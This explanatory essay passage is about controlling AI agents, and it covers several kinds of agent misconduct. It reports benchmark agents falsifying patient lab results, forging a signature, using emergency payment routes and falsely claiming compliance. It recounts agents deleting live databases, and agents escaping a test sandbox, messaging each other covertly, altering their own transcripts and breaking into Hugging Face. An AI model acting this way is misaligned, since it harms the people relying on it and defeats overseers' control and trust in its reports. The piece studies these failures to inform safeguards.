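Engineers would soon ignore an alarm that went off at every unusual reading. One that waits until a reading has been unusual for an hour would interrupt them far less and still catch slow changes. It would be too slow for a failed sensor, so the software has to detect the failure and hand over control automatically.

### Good scores from broken rules

An agent can also break a rule from the first day without anyone noticing. Suppose the company has one meter halfway along each street and uses it for both the reward and the cost signal. Training may then favour settings that keep the meter reading at 252.9 volts while the last house gets 255. The company's screens show lower energy losses and no violations. Evidence of the violation is in data that do not affect the agent's score, such as complaints, failed appliances and readings from a portable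 meter at the last house. The company should keep some such measurements out of the reward and check them regularly.

Language-model agents have more ways to fake good results, because they can often change the records that people use to judge them. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) puts agents under pressure to meet a performance target they cannot reach honestly. In one scenario, a clinical-trial agent has to invite at least 50 eligible patients a day, but only 30 of the 55 on file qualify. One model changed the laboratory results of the other 25 so that they passed the eligibility check, and a manager who looked only at the number of invitations would not have noticed.

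The benchmark appeared in December 2025, and a later revision covers models released in 2026. It has 40 scenarios, nearly half of them in health care. Each scenario has one version that orders the agent to reach the target and another that only stresses how much depends on reaching it. Of the 12 models, nine committed serious violations in at least a quarter of their runs. Grok 4.20 did so in 62.8 per cent and GPT-5.5 in 21.2 per cent. Claude Opus 4.7 committed no serious violations in 80 runs, but because there were only 40 scenarios, that result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 8.8 per cent on similar scenarios.

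The models could identify most of these violations as unethical when the researchers asked them to judge their own runs. GPT-5.5 rated 14 of its 17 violations as unethical, and most other models recognized an even larger share of theirs. Ignorance of the rules therefore does not explain most of the violations, and a reminder to behave ethically would add little information.

The results also varied between similar tasks. Models manipulated the data in 66.7 per cent of runs when preparing a journal submission, but in only 4.5 per cent when preparing a grant application that required much the same analysis. A company that has tested an agent on one job should not assume that it will behave the same way on another.

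Li and colleagues describe their benchmark as a stress test. They built every scenario around a conflict between the target and a rule, and such conflicts are less common in ordinary work. Language models also did the scoring, without human checks. For these reasons, the percentages do not predict how often an agent will break rules at work.

### Rules that the agent has read

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, tests a situation closer to office work, where the rule is in a company handbook and the person who assigned the task has gone home. It covers 12 open models in 97 scenarios at seven invented organizations. The agent could finish each task only by breaking a rule, so the right course was to stop and report. In half of the runs on tasks with a rule, the researchers told the agent not to stop until it had finished, and sent it back to work up to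 six times if it stopped before then.

| Where the agent finds the rule | Violations without persistence | Violations with persistence |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's instruction | 4.7 per cent | 8.5 per cent |
| In an internal document | 32.2 per cent | 43.6 per cent |

In 98.3 per cent of the document violations with persistence, the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before the agent first used one of the organization's work tools. Violation rates with persistence also varied widely between models, from 1 per cent to almost 90 per cent. The test included no proprietary models, so it does not show how the agents that many companies buy would behave.

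A research-grant payment needed two signatures but had only one. The agent tried to sign in the name of an authorized person, but the payment software rejected the signature. After a second instruction to continue, the agent sent the money using an emergency option meant for payments that a bank had returned. When the user's instruction included the two-signature rule, the same model refused to pay through all six reminders.

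An operator can therefore reduce violations by copying the important rules into each task. Removing emergency options from the agent's tools can reduce them further, because these options were the most common route to a violation in a sample that the researchers examined closely. The operator should not rely on the agent's own report, because after 60 of the 178 violations in that sample, the agent wrote that it had complied with the rule.

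### Two deleted databases

An alarm helps only if somebody can act on it in time. The voltage company's engineers have five minutes between decisions. A single command can cause harm, and a language-model agent that sends one a second can send 300 in that time.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with an agent from Replit. By his account, the agent deleted a live database with entries on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies after he had ordered a freeze on all changes. Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable (Fortune, 2025).

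PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, lost its live database in April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, blamed a Cursor coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The hosting company Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Abdelwahab, confirms that the agent found an access token, a kind of password for software, on the user's machine and used it to delete the data. The token gave access to the whole account. Railway's website allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the route the agent used had no such delay.

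| | Replit, July 2025 | PocketOS, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed by the service provider | The agent deleted data from the live database | The agent's command deleted the live database, using a token with too much access |
| Customer's account only | Eleven instructions in capital letters; 4,000 invented records | Deletion in nine seconds; a routine task that led to it; a token created only to manage web addresses |
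| Data | Recovered | Recovered |
| Provider's response | Separate databases for development and live use | A 48-hour delay on every deletion |

The details in the second row come from Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* and from the AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025), which reproduces an article from The Register. Crane confirmed the recovery, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), which had found no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

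Both customers published "confessions" written by the agents. These are poor evidence of what caused the deletions, because a language model generates an explanation afterwards, the same way it generates any other text, and the explanation may be wrong. Replit's agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the database, but he did. An investigator should start from the provider's logs.

Such a failure can cause harm even if the company later recovers all its data. Crane wrote that more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. A hospital that lost its medication records for 30 hours could injure patients.

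A token with narrower permissions would have stopped the PocketOS deletion, and a delay would have made it easy to reverse. Delays suit deletions and some payments, but the voltage company cannot wait 48 hours to change a battery setting, so it needs a shield that checks each setting before the network receives it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could find and exploit software weaknesses, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. Agents escaped from the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Because this happened during an evaluation, it is weak evidence of how often a released agent would do the same. Operators can learn more from the failures of isolation and record-keeping.

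OpenAI invited outsiders to investigate, and they published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart communicated on an unauthorized message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*. The agents had first looked for ways around the automated scoring of their tasks, and many believed the tasks were impossible, according to Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*.

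Agents left notes for one another during training runs in May. OpenAI rebuilt the service they used, but within days the agents found another way to exchange messages through it. An operator that closes one gap should keep watching for the same behaviour elsewhere. The agents also worked out how to alter and delete their own transcripts, so a company that stores its logs where an agent can reach them may lose its evidence of what the agent did.

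Even intact logs may be too long for people to read. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part, and were not confident they would have noticed if it had lied to them. A regulated company could reduce this problem by giving each agent a smaller job with a log short enough for a person to check.

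Other developers have had similar incidents. A METR report from May 2026 documented 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The Czech broadcaster ČT24 reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases of unauthorized access to other companies' systems, and that Google has confirmed that its model entered three companies' systems in one test. None of these counts gives a failure rate without the number of runs in which nothing happened.

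OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot" and promised stronger isolation, less internet access and closer monitoring.

### What supervisors asked the banks

All the major American banks use language-model agents, for example in payments and wealth management. Federal supervisors' April 2026 model-risk guidance excludes such agents, so in October the supervisors were still finding out what banks do with them. The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation asked banks what limits they put on their agents, who approves and monitors the agents' actions, whether the banks can reconstruct the agents' decisions, and how they would shut the agents down (Reuters, in Khaleej Times, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say*, 2026). The supervisors had not yet told banks what the answers should be.

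European supervisors focused on recovery, asking eurozone banks to show that they could switch their AI systems off and restart them in a controlled way. They found significant gaps at some banks. British supervisors encouraged the largest banks to consider recovery systems entirely separate from their main computers, though such systems are expensive to build and maintain.

### The banks' limits and their costs

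By November 2026, several large and mid-sized American banks had tightened control of their agents in response to the Hugging Face break-in. They limited how long agents can run, how much work they can do, and which passwords and systems they can use. They were also reviewing "kill switches" and testing backup processes for jobs such as loan processing and fraud detection. *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents*, another Reuters report, published by Hindustan Times, relies on unnamed sources for this account, and some of the measures come from only one of them.

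The report gives no cost figures, but the example of a hypothetical bank can illustrate where costs arise. The bank's agent reviews 2,000 fraud alerts a day, each of which would take a person 15 minutes.

| Limit | What it guards against | Cost to the invented bank |
|---|---|---|
| One hour of running time | An agent that keeps looking for a way around an obstacle | A three-hour investigation restarts twice, and the agent rereads the file each time |
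| Fewer credentials | A powerful password used for a minor task, as at PocketOS | If staff spend five minutes fetching a record for one alert in ten, 17 hours of work a day |
| No direct access to accounts | Unauthorized changes and payments | If staff spend a minute entering each decision, 33 hours a day |
| At most 500 alerts a day | Many bad decisions before anyone notices | Staff review the other 1,500, which takes 375 hours a day |
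| Shutdown switch and backup process | An agent that the bank cannot afford to stop | 63 trained people on call to take over every alert |

*Unfinished-Bench* offers some evidence about the first limit. Persistence raised the typical number of tool calls per run from 22 to 41 and increased violations. But half of the extra violations came before the researchers first sent the agent back to work, so ending each run when the agent first stopped would have prevented at most half of them.

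The workload limit takes the most staff time, 375 hours a day, which costs $18,750 at $50 an hour. Suppose a fault makes the agent dismiss every alert, and one alert in 100 is a real fraud that costs $5,000. The limit cuts the bank's loss on a faulty day from $100,000 to $25,000, if staff catch every fraud among their own alerts. That saves $75,000, so the limit pays for itself only if the agent is faulty on at least one day in four. No bank should keep an agent that is faulty that often, and checking a sample of its decisions would expose the fault more cheaply.

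The result is very different for an agent that sends payments or trades. Suppose a fault could cost $460 million, about what Knight Capital lost, and a limit with the same daily cost would prevent three-quarters of that loss. The limit pays for itself if such a fault happens more often than once in 50 years. A shutdown switch is also worth more here, because Knight lost about $10 million a minute. If staff need five minutes to understand an alarm, the bank could lose $50 million before they press the switch, so software should trigger the switch automatically.

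An off switch is of little use without a backup process. A bank with only 16 trained reviewers could handle about 500 of its 2,000 daily alerts after shutting down the agent, so the backlog would grow by about 1,500 a day. Its managers would have a strong reason to leave an agent they doubted running.

### Are the limits prudent or excessive?

According to Reuters' sources, no such incident had harmed a bank when the banks tightened their limits. One source said the Hugging Face break-in had discouraged banks from using the latest models. If the invented bank's agent would catch two more real frauds a day than its staff do, each month that such caution delays the agent would cost $300,000. Critics of the limits can also point out that the break-in involved experimental agents with reduced safeguards that were looking for weaknesses in software, a very different task from processing loans.

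The clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If 50 banks had each used agents for a year without harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 6 per cent per bank per year, at 95 per cent confidence. Banks also have little reason to publicize a minor incident. Naresh Raheja, a risk specialist who used to work at the OCC, told Reuters that agents can behave after release in ways that testing did not reveal, which fits the benchmark results.

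The record also covers only one kind of danger. Limits on a bank's own agents do not stop outside attackers, who may use agents of their own. The security company CrowdStrike said in October that a person in China had probably used AI agents to hack South Korean banks.

Narrow credentials, protected logs and separate test systems are prudent for nearly every agent. Banks already apply similar controls to employees, the cost is modest, and the PocketOS deletion shows what can happen without them. Tight limits on running time and workload make much more sense for an agent that can move money the bank may not get back than for one that only reads documents or sorts alerts for a person to review.

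Some banks already restrict transactions by the outside AI agents their customers use. Citi lets these agents read account data through certain approved providers but not make transactions, according to IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*. Bank of America's chief executive said the bank was working with AI companies to ensure that a person authorizes any money leaving an account.

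A bank can raise its agent's workload limit in steps as the agent builds up a clean record, but it should lower the limit again when the supplier replaces the model. Li and colleagues ran the same scenarios on older and newer models from nine product families. The violation rate fell in five families and rose in four. Most of the changes were small enough to be due to chance, but the rises from 6.3 per cent with GPT-5.1 to 21.2 per cent with GPT-5.5 and from 40 per cent with Grok 4.1 to 62.8 per cent with Grok 4.20 were not.
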